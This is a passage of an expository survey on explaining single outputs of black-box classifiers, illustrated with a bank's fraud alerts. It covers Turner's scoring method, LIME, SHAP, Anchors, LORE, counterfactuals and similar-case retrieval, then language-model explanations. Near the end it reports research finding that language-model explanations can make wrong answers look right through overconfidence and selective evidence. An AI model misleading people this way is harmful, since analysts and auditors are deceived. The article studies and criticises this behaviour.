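The remaining five alerts satisfy none of the statements. For such cases, Turner includes a null explanation, a statement that is true of every case and therefore scores 1 − 1 = 0. It also prevents the system from choosing a statement with a negative score. For example, if "paid with chip and PIN" were true of 20 alerts and 5,940 other cases, it would score 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40, so the system would choose the null explanation instead.

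An observer that can return the null explanation doesn't have to report something suspicious about every payment. The null explanation means only that no statement in the set is both true of the case and more common among alerts than among other cases, so there may still be strong evidence of fraud.

Turner's 2015 paper set out axioms, or formal conditions, for a sensible explanation system. He presents the score as one way to build such a system and notes that it is convenient to compute. Some desirable properties follow from the formula. The classifier's own rule scores 1 because it is true of every alert and no other case, so the observer selects it whenever it is simple enough to be in the set. Apart from the null explanation, no statement can be selected for both an alert and a non-alert, because swapping the two groups reverses the sign of its score.

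The score is also proportional to the covariance between the statement and the classifier's output, which measures how far the two tend to be true together. If f is the classifier's output (1 for an alert and 0 otherwise) and p is the share of cases that raise alerts:

Cov(E, f) = P(E and alert) − P(E) × p = p(1 − p) × S(E)

For the spending abroad, the covariance is 0.0070 − 0.0268 × 0.01 = 0.006732, which equals 0.0099 × 0.68. The factor p(1 − p), here 0.0099, is the same for every statement, so covariance and S rank the statements in the same order. Turner's score therefore measures an association across all of the bank's cases. The flagged card determines which statements are eligible but does not affect their scores.

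### Why the winner matches so many unflagged cases

"Over $1,700 spent abroad" is true of 268 cases, and only 70 of those, or 26%, raised an alert. An analyst who read the reason as a rule would expect 268 alerts, almost four times the actual number. The combined statement is more precise, since 65 of the 115 cases it covers, or 57%, raised an alert.

The combined statement scores lower because it leaves out five more alerts. There are 99 times as many unflagged cases as alerts, so one alert counts as much as 99 unflagged cases. Adding the purchases at home rules out 148 unflagged cases, which raises the score by about 0.015, but leaving out the five alerts lowers it by 0.05.

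With these counts, the system could never report the combined statement, because whenever both parts are true, the statement about spending abroad is also true and scores higher. But Turner's example of a reason combines the same two facts.

If the bank selected statements by precision alone, it would favour very narrow ones. A statement that gave the flagged card's spending to the cent might be true of that case only, which would give it a precision of 100%. Its score under Turner's formula would be 0.01, because it covers one alert in 100.

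Titan's table is closer to selecting by precision. If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, a bin's expected score is the share of its cases that raised an alert. The bin with the highest share is therefore the closest to an alert's score of 1. The minimum bin size prevents the table from using a bin that describes a single payment.

The winning statement under Turner's score can also change when the classifier doesn't. Suppose 990 unflagged cards have over $1,700 of spending abroad in the holiday season, and 250 of them also have the purchases at home, while the counts for alerts stay the same. The statement about spending abroad then scores 0.60 and the combined statement about 0.625, so the combined statement wins. The bank therefore has to decide which customers and months count as typical, and an auditor needs to know those choices to reproduce a reason.

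### Finding the best threshold

So far, someone has chosen the $1,700 threshold in advance, but Turner's system can select thresholds itself. The designer supplies M functions that each calculate a number from a case, and the system considers the statement "this number is at most a" for every possible threshold a. Adding the negative of a function covers "at least a" statements. The designer can include a combined statement by adding a function that equals 1 when both parts are true and 0 otherwise.

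Searching all thresholds for each alert would be slow, so Turner divides the work between two algorithms. The first runs once, before any alert needs a reason:

1. Draw n typical cases that the classifier flags and n that it does not.
2. For each function and each threshold, calculate the share of each group that satisfies the statement. The difference between the shares is an estimate of S.
3. For each value a future case might have, store the best threshold that would make the statement true of that case.

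The second algorithm runs for each alert. It calculates the M numbers for the flagged case, looks up the stored threshold and score for each, and reports the statement with the highest score. Like Titan's program, it doesn't need to run the classifier again at that stage.

Suppose the function is the amount spent abroad:

| Statement | True of alerts (out of 100) | True of other cases (out of 9,900) | S |
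|---|---|---|---|
| Over $500 abroad | 80 | 1,485 | 0.65 |
| Over $1,700 abroad | 70 | 198 | 0.68 |
| Over $3,000 abroad | 40 | 50 | 0.395 |

If these are the only thresholds, a card with $1,900 spent abroad gets the reason "over $1,700". A card with $5,000 gets the same reason, because the $3,000 statement is true but scores lower. A card with $900 gets "over $500". The threshold in a reason is the one that best separates alerts from other cases in general, so the analyst can't assume that spending $1,600 would have prevented the alert.

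### How many cases the observer needs

The estimates of S come from samples, so the system may pick the wrong statement by chance. Turner gives a number of samples that limits this error:

n = ⌈8 log(4M/δ) / ε²⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and the logarithm is natural. With n samples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the chosen statement's true score is within ε of the best available score. For 100 functions and δ = ε = 0.05, n = ⌈8 × log(8,000) / 0.0025⌉ = 28,760.

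Adding functions increases the required number of samples, n, only slightly, since 10,000 functions would require about 43,500 samples. Greater accuracy requires many more samples, because halving ε quadruples n. An ε of 0.05 is too large to determine whether the spending abroad or the combined statement scores higher, since their scores differ by only about 0.035. For an ε of 0.035, n rises to about 58,700.

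The first algorithm needs n cases of each kind, and alerts are rare. At the bank's alert rate of 1%, it would take about 2.9 million typical cases to collect 28,760 alerts, and the log has only 100. The bank could use a much longer log or generate realistic cases and submit them to the classifier, although the reasons would then depend on how realistic those cases were. The formula's guarantee holds for any classifier, so a smaller sample may well work in practice. With 100 alerts, however, the choice between the first statement and the combined one depends on the five alerts that satisfy the first but not the combined one.

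### What the system found in photographs of faces

Turner's 2016 paper extends the method to statements that the system learns itself, each of which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. On a sample that is half alerts and half other cases, a statement's error rate equals (1 − S)/2, which is 16% for the statement about spending abroad. Maximising S is therefore equivalent to minimising this error rate, so the system can use standard software for training linear classifiers.

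A third algorithm picks a case at random from a pool and fits a linear classifier to a balanced sample. It puts more than half of the total weight on the chosen case so that the resulting statement is likely to be true of that case. It then removes from the pool every case that the classifier gets right, and repeats until the pool is empty. The other two algorithms choose among these statements as before.

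Turner demonstrated this on a program that recognises seven political figures in photographs. The program reduces each 1,850-pixel image to 150 numbers and classifies it with a support vector machine, a type of classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes. Its programmers had trained it on 966 photographs. To get a yes-or-no output, Turner treated one person's name as the alert and every other name as no alert. His 2015 paper used the original method to explain why the classifier had mistaken Hugo Chávez for George W. Bush.

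The newer example is a photograph of Colin Powell that the classifier labelled correctly. The learned statement works like a template. Light and dark areas of the photograph that match the template count towards "Powell", and mismatches count against. The photograph's net balance was 1.6%, above the threshold of 0.5%, and the statement scored 0.865. Much of the match came from dark shading on the left side of Powell's chin and below his left eye, and from his nostrils and smile lines. Turner points out that many of the training photographs of Powell are lit from his right. The classifier may therefore recognise Powell partly by how photographers lit him, which the label alone would not reveal.

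This is a useful clue, but it doesn't show that the shading caused the label. Turner calculated the score on artificial images sampled from a bell-shaped distribution, not on real photographs. He also created an altered version of the photograph for which the statement is false, but did not report whether the classifier still labelled it "Powell", which would have been a direct test. The template is also easier to follow as a picture than as the weighted sum of dozens of figures about a card that an analyst at the bank would see.

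### A typical reason for an unusual alert

A statement can rank first under Turner's score even if it had nothing to do with the alert. Suppose the bank's classifier has several independent triggers. One responds to cards with over $1,700 of spending abroad, but only in a country where the customer has not used the card before. Another responds to a particular payment terminal, as in the earlier example. The terminal appears in 12 of the 100 alerts and in no unflagged cases.

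A customer has been on holiday in the same country for two weeks and spends $1,900 there in one day, partly through that terminal. The classifier flags the card because of the terminal. Both "over $1,700 spent abroad" and "paid through this terminal" are true of the card, so both are eligible. The first scores 0.68 and the second 0.12, so the observer reports the spending.

The reported reason is true of the customer and typical of the bank's alerts, but this alert did not depend on it. The correct statement was in the set, and every case that satisfied it raised an alert. The observer did not select it because it applied to few alerts, and would reject it for the same reason on every card that also satisfied one of the higher-scoring statements.

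The bank would need a different standard for a reason, not more data, because the scores in this example are already exact. One candidate from logic is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of facts about a case that guarantees the classifier's output whatever the other facts are. "Paid through this terminal" meets this standard, but "over $1,700 spent abroad" does not, because 198 cards fit that description without raising an alert.

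According to *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022), an abductive explanation can always be found for a classifier whose workings are known, provided the number of possible inputs is finite. The result does not extend to black boxes in general, where the explainer has only partial knowledge of the classifier. An observer could try to fill the gaps by querying the classifier, but the number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of features. If a case has 20 other yes-or-no features, the observer would have to test all 1,048,576 combinations of them to confirm that the terminal alone guarantees an alert.

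### What explaining single cases gains

Turner argues that explaining one output is much easier than explaining a whole classifier. A summary of the classifier has to be right about every kind of case, while the reason for an alert only has to be a simple statement about the case that triggered it. The bank can therefore keep its most accurate classifier, however complex, and still give its analysts short reasons.

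As a surrogate for the bank's classifier, the statement about spending abroad would miss 30 alerts and wrongly flag 198 other cases, for a fidelity of 97.7%. A surrogate that never raised an alert would have a higher fidelity, 99%. But the statement can help an analyst understand the 70 alerts that satisfy it, and the observer can use different statements for the remaining 30.

Turner found a similar contrast in a test on German credit data, where the classifier was a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features. For 99% of the test cases, his system gave a reason based on either the applicant's credit history or the status of their current account. But when he restricted the classifier to those two features, its predictions differed from the full version's in 22.4% of cases.

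The reasons varied in quality. "No checking account" scored 0.491, while the other three that the system used scored between 0.244 and 0.275, so they were only modestly more common on one side of the decision than on the other. The weakest, a loan of less than 22 months, appeared in 1% of cases, for applicants who otherwise looked low-risk. Turner could not explain why the classifier treated shorter loans as riskier. Such an oddity could prompt a developer to examine the classifier, which Turner also intended as a use for the system.

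As Guidotti and colleagues note, Turner tested his system on logistic regression and support vector machines. He did not test it on working fraud alerts, his motivating example. In the 1990s, Titan's patent had already exploited the easier task of explaining single cases without reducing a classifier's accuracy, though Turner describes his method as the first to do so. The patent's table attached reasons to individual payments and left the neural network unchanged. Turner's contribution was to state exactly what conditions a reason must satisfy and to calculate how many samples it takes to find a good one.

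## Local models, feature scores, counterfactuals and similar cases

Turner's score and Titan's table both use statistics from many past cases, so neither shows how the classifier would respond if one detail of the flagged case changed. Most other observers test this by submitting altered copies of the case to the classifier, then turn its responses into a set of weights, a rule or an example. This takes more queries per alert, but the reason they give is based on how the classifier treats cases like the flagged one.

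### A linear model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate to the classifier's behaviour near a single case. A linear model, which adds up weighted features, is usually too simple to imitate a complex classifier everywhere. It may still imitate it well for cards that closely resemble the flagged one. LIME works as follows:

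1. Describe the case with yes-or-no features that a person can understand, such as "over $1,700 spent abroad".
2. Make N copies of the case, each with a random selection of these features switched off. For a card, that could mean replacing the spending abroad with a typical amount.
3. Submit each copy to the classifier and record the output.
4. Fit a linear model with at most K features to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

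The fit minimises the weighted squared error:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for the copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output, and D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original case x. The width σ determines how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The finished linear model's K weights are the explanation. A feature with a positive weight pushed the output towards an alert, and one with a negative weight pushed it away.

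LIME needs only query access to the classifier, which can return either a score or a class. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one output of a 1,000-tree classifier in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes. At 5,000 queries per alert, explaining the bank's 100 alerts would require 500,000 queries.

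The weights can show that a classifier works for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on new messages from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

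Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies random sampling as another source of error. Two runs on the same alert use different copies, so they can produce different weights.

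### Dividing the score among the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the classifier's score for a case among the case's features. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together.

The calculation starts from a base value, the classifier's average output when none of the card's features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. The credit can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

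φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The factor in the first brackets is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The base value and the Shapley values always add up to the actual score. If the bank's classifier has a base value of 0.04 and gives a card 0.93, SHAP might credit 0.50 to the spending abroad, 0.24 to the type of shop and 0.15 to the time of day. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. LIME's weights need not have it. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that combine local accuracy with two other properties: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the classifier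 changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is slow. With 30 features, there are more than a billion sets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer an approximation, Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model to altered copies as LIME does but gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features. Kernel SHAP needs only queries to the classifier and a set of typical cases. Tree SHAP, a faster version for decision trees, needs access to the trees themselves, so the supplier of the bank's classifier could run it but an outside observer could not.

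Kernel SHAP usually fills in the unknown features with values from other cases, as if the features were independent. This can produce impossible cards, such as one with $1,900 spent abroad and only $40 spent in total. The classifier still scores such a card, and that score affects the explanation.

### When an alert needs both features, or either one

Very different classifiers can have equal Shapley values. Suppose one classifier raises an alert only if a card shows both large spending abroad and purchases at home, while another raises an alert if the card shows either. The flagged card has both features, and the baseline is a card with neither.

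| | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Output with spending abroad only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with purchases at home only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing one feature | Alert clears | Alert remains |
| Effect of removing both | Alert clears | Alert clears |

The two features can be revealed in either order. For the classifier that needs both, a feature scores 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. For the classifier that needs only one, the scores are reversed. Each feature's average score is therefore 0.5 for both classifiers.

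An analyst would need to know which classifier raised the alert. Suppose the cardholder proves that a shop recorded the wrong country, so there was no spending abroad. Correcting the record clears the first classifier's alert, but the second's remains because of the purchases at home. The analyst can't tell which will happen from an explanation that gives each feature a score of 0.5.

With a different baseline, SHAP can give the two classifiers different scores. In the bank's log, about 2.7% of cards have over $1,700 of spending abroad and about 50% have the purchases at home. If SHAP uses these typical cards as its baseline and treats the features as independent, it gives the spending 0.73 and the purchases 0.25 for the classifier that requires both. The purchases get less because half of all cards have them. For the classifier that requires either, SHAP gives each feature 0.24, with a base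 value of 0.52. An analyst would still need to know how the classifier combines the features to tell from these scores what effect removing one would have.

LIME's scores depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance from the original card. If all four versions of the card count equally, LIME also gives each feature 0.5 for both classifiers. If instead the original has a weight of 1, each copy missing one feature has a weight of 0.5, and the copy missing both has a weight of 0.1, each feature gets 0.8 for the classifier that requires both features and 0.2 for the one that requires either. The scores change because the copies missing one feature are closer to the original and now count more in the fit than the copy missing both.

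### Rules with a guaranteed precision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, later argued that its users cannot tell which other cases a set of weights applies to. In *Anchors* (2018), they described an alternative that gives a rule nearly sufficient for the classifier's output. A rule's precision is the share of the cases satisfying it that get the same output as the flagged case, and its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. An anchor is a rule that the flagged case satisfies and whose precision is at least a threshold τ, which the paper sets at 95%. The method should choose the anchor with the greatest coverage.

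This standard reverses Turner's ranking. "Over $1,700 spent abroad" has a precision of 26%, while the same statement combined with purchases at home reaches about 57% and ranks first. Neither is close to 95%, so Anchors would keep searching.

In its simplest form, the search starts with an empty rule, which is true of every case. It tries adding each condition that is true of the flagged case, keeps the one that gives the highest estimated precision, and repeats until the rule is precise enough. At the bank, adding "in a new country" to the condition about spending abroad would reproduce one of the classifier's triggers, so the rule would have 100% precision. For the customer on holiday, "paid through this terminal", which was not selected using Turner's score, would be precise enough by itself.

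The observer cannot calculate the precision exactly, so it estimates it from queries and requires a high probability, 1 − δ, that the true precision is at least τ. The log's 12 alerts from that terminal are too few, because a rule with a true precision of only 78% would produce 12 alerts in 12 cases about one time in 20. To rule out a precision below 95% with the same confidence, the observer would need 59 queries with the terminal held fixed, and all 59 would have to raise an alert. Anchors reduces the number of queries by concentrating them on the leading candidate rules instead of testing every rule equally often.

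The guarantee depends on where the test cases come from. For tabular data, Anchors keeps the conditions in the rule fixed and copies the rest of the record from another case. If the bank tests "over $1,700 spent abroad" this way, many test cases will combine that spending with the record of a customer who has never left the country. The classifier will probably flag most of these, because the country is new to the customer. The estimated precision could then be far higher than the 26% in the log, where many customers with large spending abroad are regular travellers.

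*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains that the standard Anchors software looks for the shortest rule rather than maximising coverage directly, since shorter rules tend to cover more cases. The Alan Turing Institute lists further limitations. Anchors has to divide continuous features, such as an amount, into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and it may find no rule if the required precision is too high. It also needs a lot of sampling, which *MAnchors* (2025) aims to reduce by storing rules and adapting them to new cases.

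### A small decision tree around the case

LORE, from Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, produces a rule for the decision together with rules for changing it. It has three stages:

1. Use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines cases and keeps the most suitable, to create artificial cases similar to the flagged one. Half of them should get the same output from the classifier and half the opposite output.
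2. Fit a decision tree to these cases.
3. Follow the flagged case through the tree to find the rule for its output, then search the other branches for the fewest changes that lead to the opposite output.

In one of its examples, a 22-year-old with no job and no car is refused a loan of 10,000. The rule for the refusal is that the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and wants more than 5,000. The tree also shows that the applicant would get a loan if they either were over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less, or worked as a clerk and owned a car.

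LORE differs from LIME mainly in using a balanced set of cases. Random changes to a flagged card may produce hundreds of copies without an alert and only a few with one, which gives a surrogate little information about where the output switches. LORE deliberately creates cases on both sides of that boundary. It also requires that the observer can query the classifier as often as necessary. This is realistic for a bank testing its own system, but might be expensive if a supplier charges for each score.

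The rules are exact only for the tree. If the tree fits the classifier badly near the flagged case, a change that clears the alert in the tree may not clear it in the classifier. The observer can check each suggested change with one more query to the classifier.

### The smallest change that clears an alert

Some observers search for such a change without first fitting a surrogate. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that certain variables had certain values, and that the output would have been different if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. In the paper's example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 would have received the loan with an income of £45,000.

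To find a counterfactual, they look for an altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the original case x and gets the desired output y′. They minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes to the features, dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. Dividing a change in the feature by the MAD makes the change count for less if the feature normally varies a lot. Suppose the MAD of a card's daily spending is $60 and the MAD of its number of purchases is 1. If either $300 less spending or two fewer purchases would clear an alert, the distances are 5 and 2, so the observer reports the change with the smaller distance, two fewer purchases.

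This measure can fail for rare behaviour such as spending abroad. If more than half of the bank's cards spend nothing abroad, the median and the MAD are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. The bank would have to choose another scale for that feature, and its choice would affect which counterfactuals the observer finds.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, admission test score and earlier grade average. With an unscaled distance, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. It also gave race fractional and negative values, though the data recorded race only as 0 or 1, until the researchers restricted it to those two values. With the MAD distance, the search did not change the grade averages, and it produced sentences such as "If your LSAT was 34.0,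 you would have an average predicted score".

For both Black students in the sample, the counterfactual changed their race to white as well as their test score, which showed that the network's prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, even though the same network had scored them. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

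The same warning applies to the classifier that needs both features. "Without the spending abroad, there would have been no alert" is true, but so is the same statement about the purchases at home. An observer that reports only one suggests that the other didn't matter. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, found by starting the search from different random points.

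Despite their paper's title, their search needs the classifier's gradient as well as its outputs. The gradient shows how the output changes with a tiny change to each input. The program that finds the explanation therefore needs access to the classifier's internals, even though the person who receives the explanation doesn't. The bank's 500 decision trees have no useful gradient, because their score stays flat and then jumps when a value crosses a threshold. An observer at the bank would need a query-based search like LORE's.

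A counterfactual about an alert also has limited use as advice, since a cardholder can't undo a payment. It may be more useful for finding errors. If it shows that the alert depended on the payment being abroad, the cardholder knows to check the recorded country first.

### Similar earlier cases

An observer can also show the analyst a similar past case. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) proposes a method that begins much as LIME did 11 years later. It makes copies of the case being explained, each with one feature altered, runs them through the black box, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving closer copies more weight. It then searches the original training data for the nearest case, weighting each feature by the size of its coefficient.

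The weights matter because the nearest case overall may be similar in features that don't affect the black box's output. Two cards may match in age, shop type and time of day but differ in spending abroad. If the classifier responds mainly to that spending, a card with a similar amount of it is a better precedent, even if it matches less well overall.

Nugent and Cunningham tested this on a neural network that estimates blood alcohol levels. In one example, the network predicted a level of 26 for a 79-kilogram man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The system retrieved the case of a man who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a measured level of 21. Its output also listed the longer drinking time and the smaller amount as factors that had lowered the second man's level. For someone who had drunk nothing, the system listed the amount drunk as the only important feature, since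 weight and sex make no difference without alcohol.

The system was built only for predicting quantities, and classification was left to future work. Changing one feature at a time would fail on a classifier that raises an alert when either of two features is present. If both are present, removing one doesn't clear the alert, so both would get a weight of zero and the search would ignore the only two features that mattered.

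Finding similar cases also requires the training data, which a supplier may not share and which may contain details of other customers. Unlike weights and rules, a past case can provide some evidence about fraud, because the bank may know how it ended. This requires that the observer can retrieve honest customers' payments as well as thieves'.

### A second network that learns to explain

All of these methods require a new search or fit for each case. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) instead train a second network, the Explainer, to produce attributions for an image classifier. The Explainer takes an image and outputs a mask for each class, with values between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each pixel to keep. Once trained, it explains a new image in a single pass.

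During training, the classifier stays fixed and the Explainer adjusts its masks to reduce a loss with four parts:

L = L(classification) + λ₁ L(entropy) + λ₂ L(area) + λ₃ L(smoothness)

The classification term is low if the classifier still recognises the right objects when given only the part of the image that the mask keeps. The entropy term is low if the classifier's prediction from the rest of the image is uncertain. The area term favours small masks, because the Explainer could otherwise make both terms low by keeping the whole image. The smoothness term discourages scattered pixels.

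The classifier is a black box here only in that nobody has to understand it. Training the Explainer requires the classifier's training data, the correct labels, and the ability to pass gradients back through the classifier. Stalder and colleagues tested the method on photographs, not on records like the bank's.

Training the Explainer on the correct labels would cause a problem with fraud alerts. The Explainer learns to highlight whatever supports the true class, on the assumption that the classifier is nearly always right about its training data. If the bank's classifier raised as many false alerts on its training data as it does now, the Explainer would learn, for most flagged payments, to highlight evidence that the payment is legitimate. Stalder and colleagues note that when a classifier produces many false positives, its own outputs might be better labels.

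### Use on alerts in 2025 and 2026

Much of the published work describes prototypes, so it is hard to establish which of these methods banks and security centres were using in 2025 and 2026. One recent example, *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025), adds explanations to KAIROS, a neural network that detects intrusions. KAIROS predicts the type of each event on a computer, such as a program reading a file, and raises an alert when enough events in a period differ from its predictions. PROVEX uses three explainers that learn which events the network's output depends on. They are closer to the Explainer's masks than to LIME, and they need access to the network itself.

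Dhanuka and Rastogi tested it on a recorded attack from 2018, in which a web server started a command shell, a program that runs typed commands. They removed individual events from the record and ran the detector again:

| Removed event | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains? |
|---|---|---|
| Web server starts a shell | −78% | No |
| Shell accesses a library file | −52% | No |
| Shell connects to an outside address | −41% | No |
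| Login service accesses a log | −3% | Yes |
| Scheduled task accesses a temporary file | −1% | Yes |

Removing any one of the top three events cleared the alert, as with the classifier that needs both features. The three reductions add up to 171%, so they can't be read as separate shares of the score. Dhanuka and Rastogi also consider the opposite case, in which either of two events would be enough to trigger the alert, and warn that an ordinary explainer might pick one arbitrarily. Their third explainer averages over many possible masks and could give both events medium importance.

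The slowest explainer took about three to five seconds per event, and one run without a graphics processor took about 30 seconds. Dhanuka and Rastogi had not built the planned analyst screen or run a formal user study, so PROVEX shows that such explanations are feasible for security alerts but not that security centres use them.

The table below compares the seven kinds of observer, with invented examples from the bank.

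| Observer | Question it answers | What it needs | What the analyst might read |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which features matter most near this case? | Queries | "Spending abroad raised the score most. Use of chip and PIN lowered it." |
| SHAP | How much of the score does each feature account for? | Queries and typical cases | "Average score 0.04. Spending abroad added 0.50." |
| Anchors | Which facts are almost enough for an alert? | Queries and typical cases | "At least 95% of cards used at this terminal raise an alert." |
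| LORE | What separates this case from similar ones without an alert? | Many queries | "Over $1,700 spent in a new country. No alert if the country is familiar." |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that clears the alert? | Gradients, or a search by queries | "With two fewer purchases, there would have been no alert." |
| Similar case | Which past case is closest in the features that matter? | Queries and training data | "A card with similar spending abroad in May turned out to be stolen." |
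| Trained network | Which parts of the input are enough for the output? | Gradients, training data and labels | The payment record with the country and amount highlighted |

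## Reasons written by language models

Norvig's proposal to have one system explain another has become much easier to carry out since 2017. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can turn a payment record into a readable paragraph without training on the bank's data. Unlike with Titan's table, nobody has to write the reasons in advance. How much the paragraph can reveal about the classifier depends on what information the language model is given.

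| What the language model receives | Example | What its reason can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| The case and the fact of the alert | The payment record and the word "alert" | General knowledge about fraud |
| Test results as well | SHAP values, or the classifier's outputs for altered payments | How the classifier treats similar payments |
| The classifier's internal states as well | Values computed inside a neural network | Possibly the computation itself |

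### The record and the word "alert"

In the earlier case, a holiday customer spent $1,900 abroad in one day, partly through a terminal that the classifier flags. If the bank gives a language model this record and asks why the classifier raised an alert, the model might write: "The card shows $1,900 of purchases abroad in a single day. Thieves often spend heavily on a stolen card before the owner notices." An analyst would probably find this convincing, but the classifier raised the alert because of the terminal.

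Now suppose the bank replaces its classifier with one that ignores terminals and flags every card with over $1,500 of spending abroad. This classifier flags the card too. The language model receives the same record and the same word, so it gives the same reason, apart from random variation in the wording. If g is the language model, x is the case, and classifiers f₁ and f₂ both flag x, then:

g(x, f₁(x)) = g(x, f₂(x)) = g(x, alert)

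The language model's reason therefore can't depend on which classifier raised the alert. It may still be correct, because the model's training text describes many of the signs that fraud detectors use, and many classifiers do use them. But it is likely to be wrong when the classifier has learned something unusual, which is when the bank most needs a correct reason.

The bank can expose part of this problem by giving the language model a false label. If the bank says that the classifier cleared the holiday payment, the language model might write that the customer has been in the country for two weeks and that the spending fits a holiday. Both paragraphs would cite true facts, even though the bank changed only one word. The bank can also label cleared payments as alerts. If the reasons for these fake alerts are as convincing as those for real ones, the analyst can't judge whether a payment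 is suspicious by how convincing the reason is.

A language model could pass this test without revealing anything about the classifier. If it responds to a fake alert with "nothing in this record looks suspicious", it has assessed the payment independently of the classifier. That may help the analyst, but the bank still has to alter the payment and run the classifier again to find out what triggered a real alert.

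Outside fraud detection, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* that when language models see only a problem and its answer, the explanations they write can make a wrong answer look right, both to people and to other language models acting as judges. The explanations reframed the question, expressed too much confidence and selected evidence that favoured the answer. Explanations of the bank's alerts could mislead in the same way, since most of those alerts are false.

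The prompt's wording may add to the problem. *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (2023) used a prompt stating that the classifier had "correctly predicted the label". If the bank included this statement with every alert, the statement would be false for four out of five alerts.

The bank could copy a step from the same work. The language model lists the words that it predicts are responsible for the label, then changes as few words as possible to produce a text that should get a different label. The researchers run this new text through the classifier to see whether the label changes. For the holiday payment, the language model would probably suggest removing the spending abroad. If the bank removed it but kept a small payment through the terminal, the alert would remain, and the bank could reject the reason after a single query. However, this checks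 only one guess, and if the language model changes several details at once, a cleared alert doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Explanations of network traffic and card alerts

PAIEL, a system for security centres, gives a language model more background knowledge but no information about the detector. Kaneko, Okada and colleagues presented *PAIEL* at a workshop in February 2026. The system is meant to explain why particular packets, the small units in which networks carry data, cause security alerts. It focuses on BACnet, a protocol that building control systems use to communicate. PAIEL identifies the operation a packet requests, looks it up in a database built from the protocol's specification, and retrieves related passages from the documents. A language model then writes an explanation from the packet and this material.

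The documents can correct the language model's mistakes. One packet, a request for a device to write to a file, contained the entry "Record Data: 12". The model wrote that the data was 12 bytes long when it lacked the documents, and correctly described 12 as the content to be written when it had them. But if one detector had flagged this packet because it arrived at night and another because it came from an unfamiliar device, PAIEL would have given the same explanation for both alerts.

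Kaneko and colleagues report a "faithfulness" score of 0.876 for PAIEL on BACnet, compared with 0.844 for a version that retrieved passages but did not use the database. This score is the share of an explanation's statements that another language model judges to be supported by the retrieved text. It therefore would not fall if the explanation misidentified the cause of the alert.

One author, a network expert, graded explanations of 19 files of BACnet traffic with real alerts. On a scale of 1 to 5, accuracy was 4.86 without documents and 4.84 with the full system, while relevance rose from 3.18 to 3.82. Seven security analysts then compared PAIEL with the language model alone. They rated PAIEL higher for speeding up their understanding (4.57 against 3.86), but slightly lower for distinguishing normal from abnormal traffic (3.29 against 3.43). With seven raters, that last difference equals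 one point from one analyst. PAIEL seems to help people read packets, but there is no sign that it helps them recognise false alerts.

Other systems gather evidence about the case itself. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes language-model agents that investigate a card fraud alert in steps, using software tools, and then write a report on the main evidence. Such a report could be more useful to an analyst than an explanation of the classifier, particularly if the agents can conclude that the payment looks legitimate. But an auditor could not use it to find out what the classifier responds to, because it assesses only the payment.

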